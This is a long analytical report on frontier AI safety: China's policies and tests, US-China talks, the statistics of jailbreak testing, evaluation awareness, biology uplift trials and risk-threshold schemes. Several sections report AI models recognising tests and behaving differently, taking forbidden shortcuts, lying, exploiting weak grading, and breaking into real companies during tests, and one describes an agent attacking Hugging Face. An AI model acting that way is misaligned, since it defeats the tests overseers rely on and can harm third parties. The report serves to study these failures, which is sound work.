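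The government has considered going much further. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options that included barring public release (CNAS 2026). Nine days after the report, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and that AI should be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. The October draft doesn't settle the matter either. According to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now.

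### State-backed tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs the country's best-known safety tests. On 10 February 2026 it released the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, which adds tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests of agents and of AI in industries such as energy and finance.

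CAICT invited companies to register for the 2026 round. It planned to test their models in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can stay out. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the risks in the new benchmark, and AI Safety in China found it unclear when CAICT would test for the rest and publish the results. A model may therefore receive a certificate from this round without being tested on whether it could help make a weapon or resist its developer.

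CAICT has published unflattering results, which is evidence that its tests are more than a formality. In July 2025 it assessed the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), focusing on how they handled code. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Early in 2026 it reported that agents running on phones and other devices rarely produced harmful content, but that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

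ChinAI notes that CAICT hides the names of the models in most of its results. Britain's AI Security Institute often does the same, but it publishes more about how hard its experts had to work to break each safeguard. CAICT's results show that two Chinese models were at high risk, but not which two or whether their developers fixed them.

A group of leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, according to AI Safety in China (2025). In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called its creation a pivotal moment but expected it to face substantial challenges at home. The association gives foreign institutes an organization to talk to, but its existence is not evidence that anyone has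 tested a particular Chinese model. CAICT's published results are more useful as evidence of testing.

A newer body, the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026, may have more influence on what developers do. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, leads the group, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a government security testing centre. The group could write national standards that turn parts of the framework into specific tests.

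### What the companies have done

In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, organised by an industry alliance that works with CAICT. Companies had signed a broader set of safety commitments by early 2025. Signing shows that a company publicly accepts certain principles, but it is weaker evidence of safety measures than a framework with thresholds and named safeguards. SaferAI found no framework to grade at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai in 2025. The clearest Chinese example of a framework comes from a research institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has also proposed a "45-degree" rule that safety should rise in step with capability.

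Some companies have recently acted as if they had a threshold, even without publishing one. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners in August 2026 and had made the weights public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Defenders therefore had at most about two months to use the model before attackers could run it themselves, which is far better than the eleven days Moonshot had planned for Kimi K3.

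Moonshot removed hacking material from the text used to train its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping general programming skills. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company does not want the weights it publishes to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot's standard does limit what it can publish, but the limit loosens each time an American company releases a better hacking model. The release raises the "absolute frontier", so Moonshot can publish a more dangerous model without breaking its word. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in British tests on simulated networks, and it could still meet the standard because stronger closed models existed. The standard also doesn't distinguish between a skill that a company offers behind filters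 and the same skill in a model file that anyone can modify.

Moonshot announced the cut eight days after the draft export controls. The draft is very unlikely to have caused the cut, because Moonshot must have chosen its training data earlier. But the company may have known what officials were considering.

Other companies show smaller signs of change. AI Safety in China reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and that DeepSeek was working to reduce reward hacking in its agents. The leaders of DeepSeek and Z.ai have both spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the new department and the public statements will be followed by real safeguards or are taking their place.

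### Does silence mean that safeguards are missing?

According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, many Chinese experts believe that their country already has a fairly comprehensive regulatory system, with several agencies overseeing different parts of the industry, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. On this view, Chinese companies show their tests to regulators and have little reason to show them to anyone else. Some observers instead conclude from the lack of published frameworks that these companies have few safeguards.

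If a company in China publishes nothing about its safeguards, that is weak evidence that it lacks good ones, because no rule requires publication and companies with good safeguards may also stay silent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of companies without good safeguards publish nothing, and that 60% of companies with good safeguards do the same. If a company initially seemed equally likely to have or lack good safeguards, its silence would raise the chance that it lacks them from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Silence would be much stronger evidence in California, where the law requires large developers to publish.

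Anyone can download an open-weight model and test how it responds to dangerous requests, so outsiders can find weak safeguards even if the developer publishes no test results. American and British government testers got Chinese open models to help with hacking without much effort. A state-affiliated think tank in China similarly found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. Knowing whether the companies also tested for this danger privately would hardly change the assessment, because they either missed the weakness or found it and released the models anyway.

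Tests of downloaded models don't measure the filters and monitoring on a Chinese company's own servers, which may be better than the safeguards in the models themselves. They also can't show how the company protects a model from theft before release, or whether it monitors agents running on its internal systems. Almost nothing is public about these areas, where undisclosed safety work could most change the overall assessment.

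Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the question. CAICT could publish results for named models on deception, loss of control and biological misuse. The regulator could disclose whether companies must test for these risks before they file a model, and how often it has delayed or refused a model because of the results. Foreign testers could try the same attacks on a company's hosted service and its downloadable weights to measure how much protection the service adds. The most persuasive evidence would be a case where a private test found a serious problem and the developer changed or withheld the model as a result. GLM-5.3's staged release may have been such a case, but without the test results, it is just as possible that the company was copying Anthropic's approach to Mythos Preview.

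### The talks between China and the United States

The US and Chinese governments held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024, which made no meaningful progress. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* points out that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. Later that year, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons.

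Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability put AI back on the US-China agenda in 2026. When Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new dialogue, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested talks could begin within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China. The White House announced two results from Xi's visit to Washington in September: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents.

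Neither the United States nor China agreed at the summit to slow AI development. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China felt the same. China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls from American AI leaders for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". The summit also produced no shared capability threshold, joint test or agreed safeguard, so it placed no new duty on any developer.

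Critics doubt that the talks between the US and China will lead to a safety agreement. Some suspect that Beijing will use them mainly to complain about chip restrictions, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that China's willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments is low, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. However, China's own guidance increasingly addresses loss of control, which is some evidence against this view because officials wrote the guidance for Chinese companies rather than American negotiators.

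Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that each country needs agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and make sure that decisions are carried out. Without them, an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process", even if the leaders act in good faith.

Even a communication channel between the US and Chinese governments could be useful if an AI agent from one country attacked a company in the other. Hugging Face didn't know at first whose model had attacked it, and a similar attack across the Pacific could easily look like the work of a hostile state. A quick message might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But a government can't pass on a warning until the developer gives it one, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

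## How much can tests prove about a safeguard?

Testers can prove that a safeguard can fail by getting past it once, but they can't prove that it will hold, because even after a thousand failed attacks the next one might work. When FAR.AI's researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, they learned that one was hard to find with their tools, but one might still exist. Failed attacks are still evidence that a safeguard works, and under some assumptions testers can calculate how strong that evidence is.

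### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a safeguard fails with the same probability p on every attempt, independently of other attempts. The chance that it holds n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. If testers see it hold n times, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that would give this result only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 3,000 attempts without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

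A safeguard that blocks most attempts can still fail because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In Gray Swan's November contest, participants broke the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one break.

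Putting the two calculations together shows how little a clean record promises against a persistent attacker.

| Test attempts without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of a break in 1,000 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

To show that there is less than a 5% chance that any of 1,000 attacks will succeed, testers need about 58,000 attempts of their own, all of which fail. The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of attacks, so a developer that expects a million attacks would need about 58 million.

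In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, applied the same formula to software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software for systems such as aircraft controls, which typically must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

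Engineers can also fix each fault as it appears, much as AI developers patch jailbreaks, and extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. Butler and Finelli calculated that this wouldn't save enough time. For one experimental program, engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the projection reached the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

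AI safeguards fall far short of aircraft standards. Every model in Gray Swan's contest failed at least 0.3% of the time, so a few thousand attempts were enough to expose a weakness. Testers can also automate their attacks and run millions of them, so the number of attempts limits them less than it limited NASA. It is harder to make those attempts resemble what real attackers will do.

### Why real attackers don't fit the formula

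The formula treats attacks as random draws from a fixed pool, but real attackers choose what to send, learn from each refusal and tell one another what works. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak may go from almost always failing to succeeding on most requests, and so may everyone who reads about it. A failure rate measured before the discovery then no longer predicts how often the safeguard will fail.

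In Gray Swan's contest, an average of 2.8% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance, a person who made only 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants averaged far more attempts than that, so nearly all of them would have succeeded. Only about one in four did, and they averaged 133 successes each.

Some of the other participants may have given up after a few messages, but much of the difference probably comes from skill and from reusing attacks that worked. The average rate therefore overstated the danger from a typical participant and understated the danger from the most successful ones, who matter more to a developer worried about catastrophe.

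Testers' attempts may not be independent either. If 3,000 test prompts are rewordings of ten basic attacks, and each basic attack either works or doesn't, the testers have in effect made ten attempts. If all ten fail, the result is compatible with up to 26% of such attacks working, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 attempts had been independent.

AISI measures how long an expert needs to find a jailbreak, which suits this situation better because it models an attack as a search. But the result only shows how long those particular experts took. A more inventive attacker might need one hour to jailbreak a system that took them seven.

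### Low scores on capability tests

Tests of what a model can do are lopsided in the same way. If a model builds a working exploit, it clearly can, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, which is a problem for a developer that wants to use a low score as proof that a model doesn't need stronger safeguards.

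In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how poor instructions affect models' scores at telling a test from real use. An earlier study had chosen five questions that worked well on one model and put them to all the others. When Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, some models' scores rose by as much as 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The earlier method had therefore understated some models' ability.

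Rare successes are also easy to miss. If a model solves a task 1% of the time and testers let it try ten times, they have a 90% chance of seeing no success. A criminal who lets it try 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one. Repeated attempts work best when the criminal can check each result quickly, for example by running an exploit to see whether it breaks in. In biology, where checking one answer may take weeks of laboratory work, a 1% success rate is much less useful.

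When testers put in more effort, a model's score gets closer to its full ability. But they can't prove that nobody will find a better method, and the extra effort may not help if the model is deliberately doing badly.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. That assumption is becoming less reliable, because models can often tell tests from real use.

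For EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, collected 413 records of models being tested and 333 of models in real use, then measured how well 12 models could tell the two kinds apart. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the test record as more test-like about 89% of the time. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model included from each company scored higher than that company's other models.

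These figures show what models can do when asked directly. A model may not consider the question during ordinary work, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how often models would notice a test unprompted. Their records of real use also came from public sources and may not resemble the companies' own traffic.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that separated test questions from real conversations, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. But when they gave the models 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had recognised a test. A monitor that reads only what a model writes could therefore miss most cases.

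But the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, so it may reflect the style of test questions rather than anything like a belief about being tested.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. The clearest recent example is in a blog post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which describes a task designed to give models an opportunity to cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

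This was a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. It also shows only how the model behaved when told about a test, not how it behaves when it works this out for itself. Still, across peralice's whole set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. A developer that looked only at the traps might think it had largely solved the problem.

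According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company studied the effect by suppressing the model's internal patterns linked to being tested. The model then cooperated more with misuse, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. This suggests that ordinary tests may make refusals look more reliable than they are. Interfering with a model's internal activity is a crude method, however, and can damage its behaviour in other ways. Heidari and colleagues found that strong interference made one model return empty answers.

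Other results are more reassuring. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

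In 43% of Anthropic's automated behaviour tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judging model found signs that Mythos had internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for earlier models was 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Without one, readers can't tell how much to adjust the company's safety results, or in which direction.

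A model that thinks it is in a simulation may also behave worse, because it reasons that nobody can get hurt, so tests could make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Several of the Claude models that broke into real companies during tests had reasoned this way. Running more tests doesn't solve either problem. Three thousand attempts without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate in tests, and three million would lower that limit, but neither limit applies to real use if the model behaves differently there.

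Heidari and colleagues describe an outside group that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned. The group decided that a result would be worthless because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

### From a test to actual harm

A model can do very well on a biology test without being much help to someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the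 other 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models had scored higher than experts on some written biology tests, so those tests were a poor guide to how much a novice would benefit.

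The researchers suggest that novices can't always recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Four in ten people with AI access never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

But the trial doesn't rule out that AI helped, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36% of the time. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of those without AI.

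When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If ten in 100 novices could do such a task with the internet alone, about 14 could do it with AI, though the true number might be from seven to 26. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

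The trial is even weaker evidence about models released since. The group with AI could use GPT-5 for only about the last two of the eight weeks, and much stronger models have followed. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people have had more practice using AI. The result is still a reason to doubt that a higher score on a written test means proportionately more danger. But Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. A real project would be harder in that it would also require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but a well-funded group would have training and persistence that the participants lacked.

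Anthropic's exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2 give some idea of what newer models add for people with more expertise (results quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. These were planning exercises, so they can't show whether the plans would have worked in a laboratory. The results also aren't directly comparable with those of the 2025 trial, which had different participants and tasks.

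Tests of safeguards can also measure the wrong thing. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares how often models refuse biology requests with how well they choose which ones to refuse. It measures the second with Youden's J, which in its simplest form is the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses 80% of both scores zero. Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model in the study but had a J close to zero, while xAI's Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 despite refusing about half as often. Grok's result is compatible with FAR.AI's finding that a later Grok model was very cheap to break, because choosing which requests to refuse is a different skill from resisting a jailbreak.

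### Ways to make the evidence stronger

One response to these limits is to combine kinds of evidence that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as a behavioural test, a study of the model's internal activity and a trial with human users. If each would miss a serious problem one time in five and their errors are independent, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time.

Butler and Finelli give a reason to be careful with such sums. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, assuming the versions would fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could justify this assumption at the level of reliability required. AI tests can share a weakness too, since a model that recognises tests could distort every test of its behaviour. Studying the model's internal activity may reveal this, but outsiders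 usually can't do that with a closed model.

Testers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. A group at OpenAI proposed removing the last answer from such a conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this left traces of the original model in the conversation. Even after the researchers had replaced the last nine messages, those traces still affected how test-like the conversation seemed.

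Developers can allow for uncertainty with a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. A developer that needs a failure rate below 1% could demand 3,000 clean attempts instead of 300. It could also add safeguards before tests prove that a model is dangerous, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 in 2025. Hong and colleagues built in a different kind of margin by giving participants models with the safety filters switched off. A margin works when people know roughly how wrong a test might be, so it is much harder to choose one for a model that may be hiding what it can do.

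Monitoring after release provides evidence from real attackers and can limit how often they try. At a break rate of 0.3%, an attacker has about a 95% chance of success over 1,000 attempts, but about 6% if the developer closes the account after 20. Opening 50 accounts would bring the chance back to 95%, so the developer also has to recognise returning attackers. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 users for 30 days for safety monitoring, which gives it some time to look for attacks it missed at first. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic also ran a one-week live programme that rewarded people for successful prompt injections.

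When it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low" because real break-ins during its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. But monitoring for such incidents can reveal a failure only after it has happened. That may be good enough for a safeguard against scams, where the developer can fix the weakness and the losses are limited. It is a poor way to discover that a model has helped someone make a pathogen, and it doesn't work for copies of a model that people run themselves.

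In *Design for Validation*, NASA researchers Johnson and Butler suggested another approach, building systems that are easier to check. They argued that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if a system has few interacting parts and those parts fail in simple ways. Some AI safeguards can meet this standard. For example, an engineer can confirm that a test computer has no internet connection. The lack of a connection would have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, whatever the models believed about their surroundings. A filter that decides whether a biology question is dangerous can't be that simple, because it has to judge what the question means and what the person asking might do with the answer.

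## Can safety readiness be measured in levels?

Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers have no agreed limit on failure rates. Several groups have proposed scales that would set how much protection a model needs at each level of danger.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which quantify an unacceptable outcome, such as how likely it is or how much harm it would do. Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model's skills but can't directly observe the likelihood of a catastrophe. But two equally skilled models reach the same capability threshold even if one has strong safeguards and the other has none, so a readiness scale has to account for safeguards as well as capability.

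### Paired indicators

SaferAI based its grades on a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues to pair two measurements. A key risk indicator is a proxy for how dangerous a model is, and a key control indicator is a proxy for how well its safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues explain that when the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a matching one. If the developer can't achieve that, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

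The matching values depend on the developer's risk tolerance, which here is the limit on residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The developer works out how an attack would unfold, then chooses pairs of values that keep residual risk within that limit.

The numbers in this hacking example are invented. Suppose that 200 criminal groups a year try to use a model to shut down an electricity company, and that the developer will accept 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. The developer's risk indicator is the share of simulated company networks that the model can break into, and its control indicator is the share of criminal groups that get past the safeguards.

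The developer estimates that one group in 1,000 would succeed with a model that could break into 10% of the networks and had no safeguards. That makes 200 × 0.001, or 0.2 attacks a year, which is ten times the tolerance, so the safeguards must stop nine groups in ten. The developer estimates that one group in 100 would succeed with a model that breaks into half the networks, and one in 20 with a model that breaks into 90%.

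| Simulated networks the model breaks into | Expected attacks a year without safeguards | Largest share of groups that may get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.2% |

The safeguards have to become 50 times as strict between the first row and the last. xAI's target for restricted questions is not tied to a risk indicator, so it stays the same however capable the model becomes.

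Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer with no stated tolerance still chooses one through its safeguards. In the example, a developer that let 5% of groups past the safeguards on the middle model would in effect accept an average of one attack every ten years. A written tolerance also helps outsiders notice when a developer loosens its standards.

Existing tests rarely measure the share of attackers who succeed. Gray Swan's rates, such as the 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, are for single attempts. At that rate, about 25% of attackers would succeed if the developer closed each attacker's account after 20 attempts and the attempts were independent. To keep the share below 1%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%. Testers would need about 6,000 attempts without a successful attack to show that the rate was that low.

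The pairs also depend on estimates of how real attackers behave. If 2,000 groups try instead of 200, a developer that meets every value in the table should still expect an attack every five years. Stelling and colleagues recommend a safety margin because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. A developer that allowed only a tenth of each share in the table would stay within its tolerance with 2,000 groups but not with 20,000, so someone still has to judge how large an error to allow for.

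The values can also go out of date after release. New software that helps the model plan might raise its score from 10% to 50% of networks without changing its weights. Safeguards that were good enough on release day would then be ten times too weak, so the developer has to keep measuring both indicators.

### Yellow lines, red lines and 45 degrees

Shanghai AI Laboratory's approach starts from a simpler rule, that safety and capability should advance equally. Yang and colleagues proposed this rule in 2024 as the "AI-45° Law". On a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a developer that follows the rule moves along a 45-degree line. Below that line, capability is ahead of safety.

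Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses two boundaries for deciding what to do with a particular model. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning of a threat that could lead to it. The researchers place these lines by considering where a model runs, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities make the harm possible.

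A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone and is suitable for routine use with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk.

The laboratory published results for 18 models in July 2025 and put none of them in the red zone.

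| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-copying | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models |

These results are now out of date, and they left out some of the strongest models available at the time. The laboratory tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but not the companies' larger models, o3 and Claude Opus 4. It rated every tested model green for cyberattacks, and nine months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

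The laboratory had seen safety scores for cyberattacks and persuasion gradually decline across newer models, although none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. A developer that looked only at the zones could have missed this trend, which is the kind of imbalance the 45-degree rule is meant to expose.

The trouble with the rule is that the angle of a line depends on the scale of the axes. Suppose that over a year a model's score on a hacking test rises by 40 points, while the time an expert needs to break its safeguards rises by 40 hours. If one point and one hour take up the same length on the chart, the line rises at 45 degrees. Plotting the same data in eight-hour working days, with one day as long as one point, lowers the angle to about 7 degrees.

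Scoring both capability and safety from 0 to 100 hides the problem of comparing them without solving it, because whoever writes each test decides how hard it is to gain a point. Concordia AI's two sets of biology questions showed this.

The two quantities can go on the same chart if both measure an effect on the same harm. In the invented hacking example, the horizontal axis could show the number of attacks expected without safeguards, and the vertical axis could show the factor by which safeguards reduce them. If each step along either axis is a tenfold increase, the three rows of the table form a straight line at 45 degrees. Residual risk is constant along this line because each tenfold increase in danger is matched by safeguards ten times as strong.

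But the line's height matters as much as its slope. A developer that accepts one attack a year, instead of one every 50 years, follows a parallel line lower down. Its safety measures can keep pace with capability indefinitely and still allow 50 times as much harm. Drawing such a chart also requires estimates of how many people would attack and how often they would succeed. The laboratory lacked these estimates for biology and wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling to say more.

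### Hazard levels set by government

On 17 November 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed that the US government define the levels itself. Targeted News Service carried his announcement of the plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). Kelly points out that nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. There is no comparable way to identify a dangerous AI model, and no agreed set of safeguards for each level of risk.

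Under his plan, the federal standards agency NIST would work with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to set the levels and the safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels and safeguards and a plan for implementing them. Companies could no longer make compliance easier by choosing a high threshold or a weak safeguard.

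The voluntary September framework from China's standards committee, TC260, also has an appendix of principles for grading AI safety risks.

Kelly took nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels as his models. Both systems start from things people can measure or observe. The Department of Energy sorts a nuclear facility mainly by how much radioactive material it holds, compared with a threshold amount for each isotope. If a building holds 60% of the threshold for one isotope and 50% for another, the fractions add up to 1.1, which puts the building over the limit of 1. Engineers can measure the material and use physics to make a reasonable estimate of the dose people would receive if it escaped.

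AI has no equivalent of that amount of material. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A test score is a better guide, but it depends partly on how hard the testers tried.

Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and match a laboratory's precautions to the organism and the work. Scientists consider how easily the organism infects people, how severe the disease is, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. They have learned much of this from past infections, whereas some of the harms people fear from AI have never happened. Stelling and colleagues note that other dangerous industries improved their practices gradually by learning from accidents, but this is a bad approach if the first accident could be irreversible.

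Laboratory precautions are also easier to check than precautions for AI. A technician can confirm that air flows into a sealed room, not out of it. And unlike a microbe in a freezer, a stored AI model can become more dangerous when somebody writes better software.

Anthropic took the idea for its AI Safety Levels from biosafety levels. It later stopped specifying safeguards for more distant levels, which suggests that the upper levels of such a scale are hard to define before anyone has seen the models they will apply to.

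Government agencies would face the same difficulty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, pointed to the lack of agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, hacking and weapons capability. The agencies could define levels without such methods, but two competent examiners might assign the same model different levels. Six months may be enough to agree on definitions, but it is probably too short to develop reliable measurements for all three dangers.

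Kelly also wants the agencies to test the levels against real incidents, which would catch some mistakes early. The attack on Hugging Face would be a good first case. OpenAI's research model would get a low level on a scale based on harm already done, and no level on a scale that applied only at release. A useful scale would have to reflect what the model could do if it got onto the internet.

### Estimating the risk that remains

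Levels are rough categories, so two models at the same level may carry quite different risks. Quantitative risk models are meant to estimate the residual risk directly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a SaferAI paper, compares two leading proposals: scenario-based estimation and threshold-setting with Bayesian networks.

In a scenario-based estimate, analysts break a harm into steps, estimate each one and combine the results, much as in the hacking example, which also combines the errors. An estimate that is the product of five numbers, each of which could be three times too high or too low, could be wrong by a factor of 243 if all five errors are in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a factor of about 12 is more typical.

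A Bayesian network links uncertain facts, such as whether a model has a dangerous skill and whether a test would reveal it. Analysts then update the probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out a severe cyberattack. A test detects this skill in 70% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the skill falls from 20% to about 8%:

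0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.077

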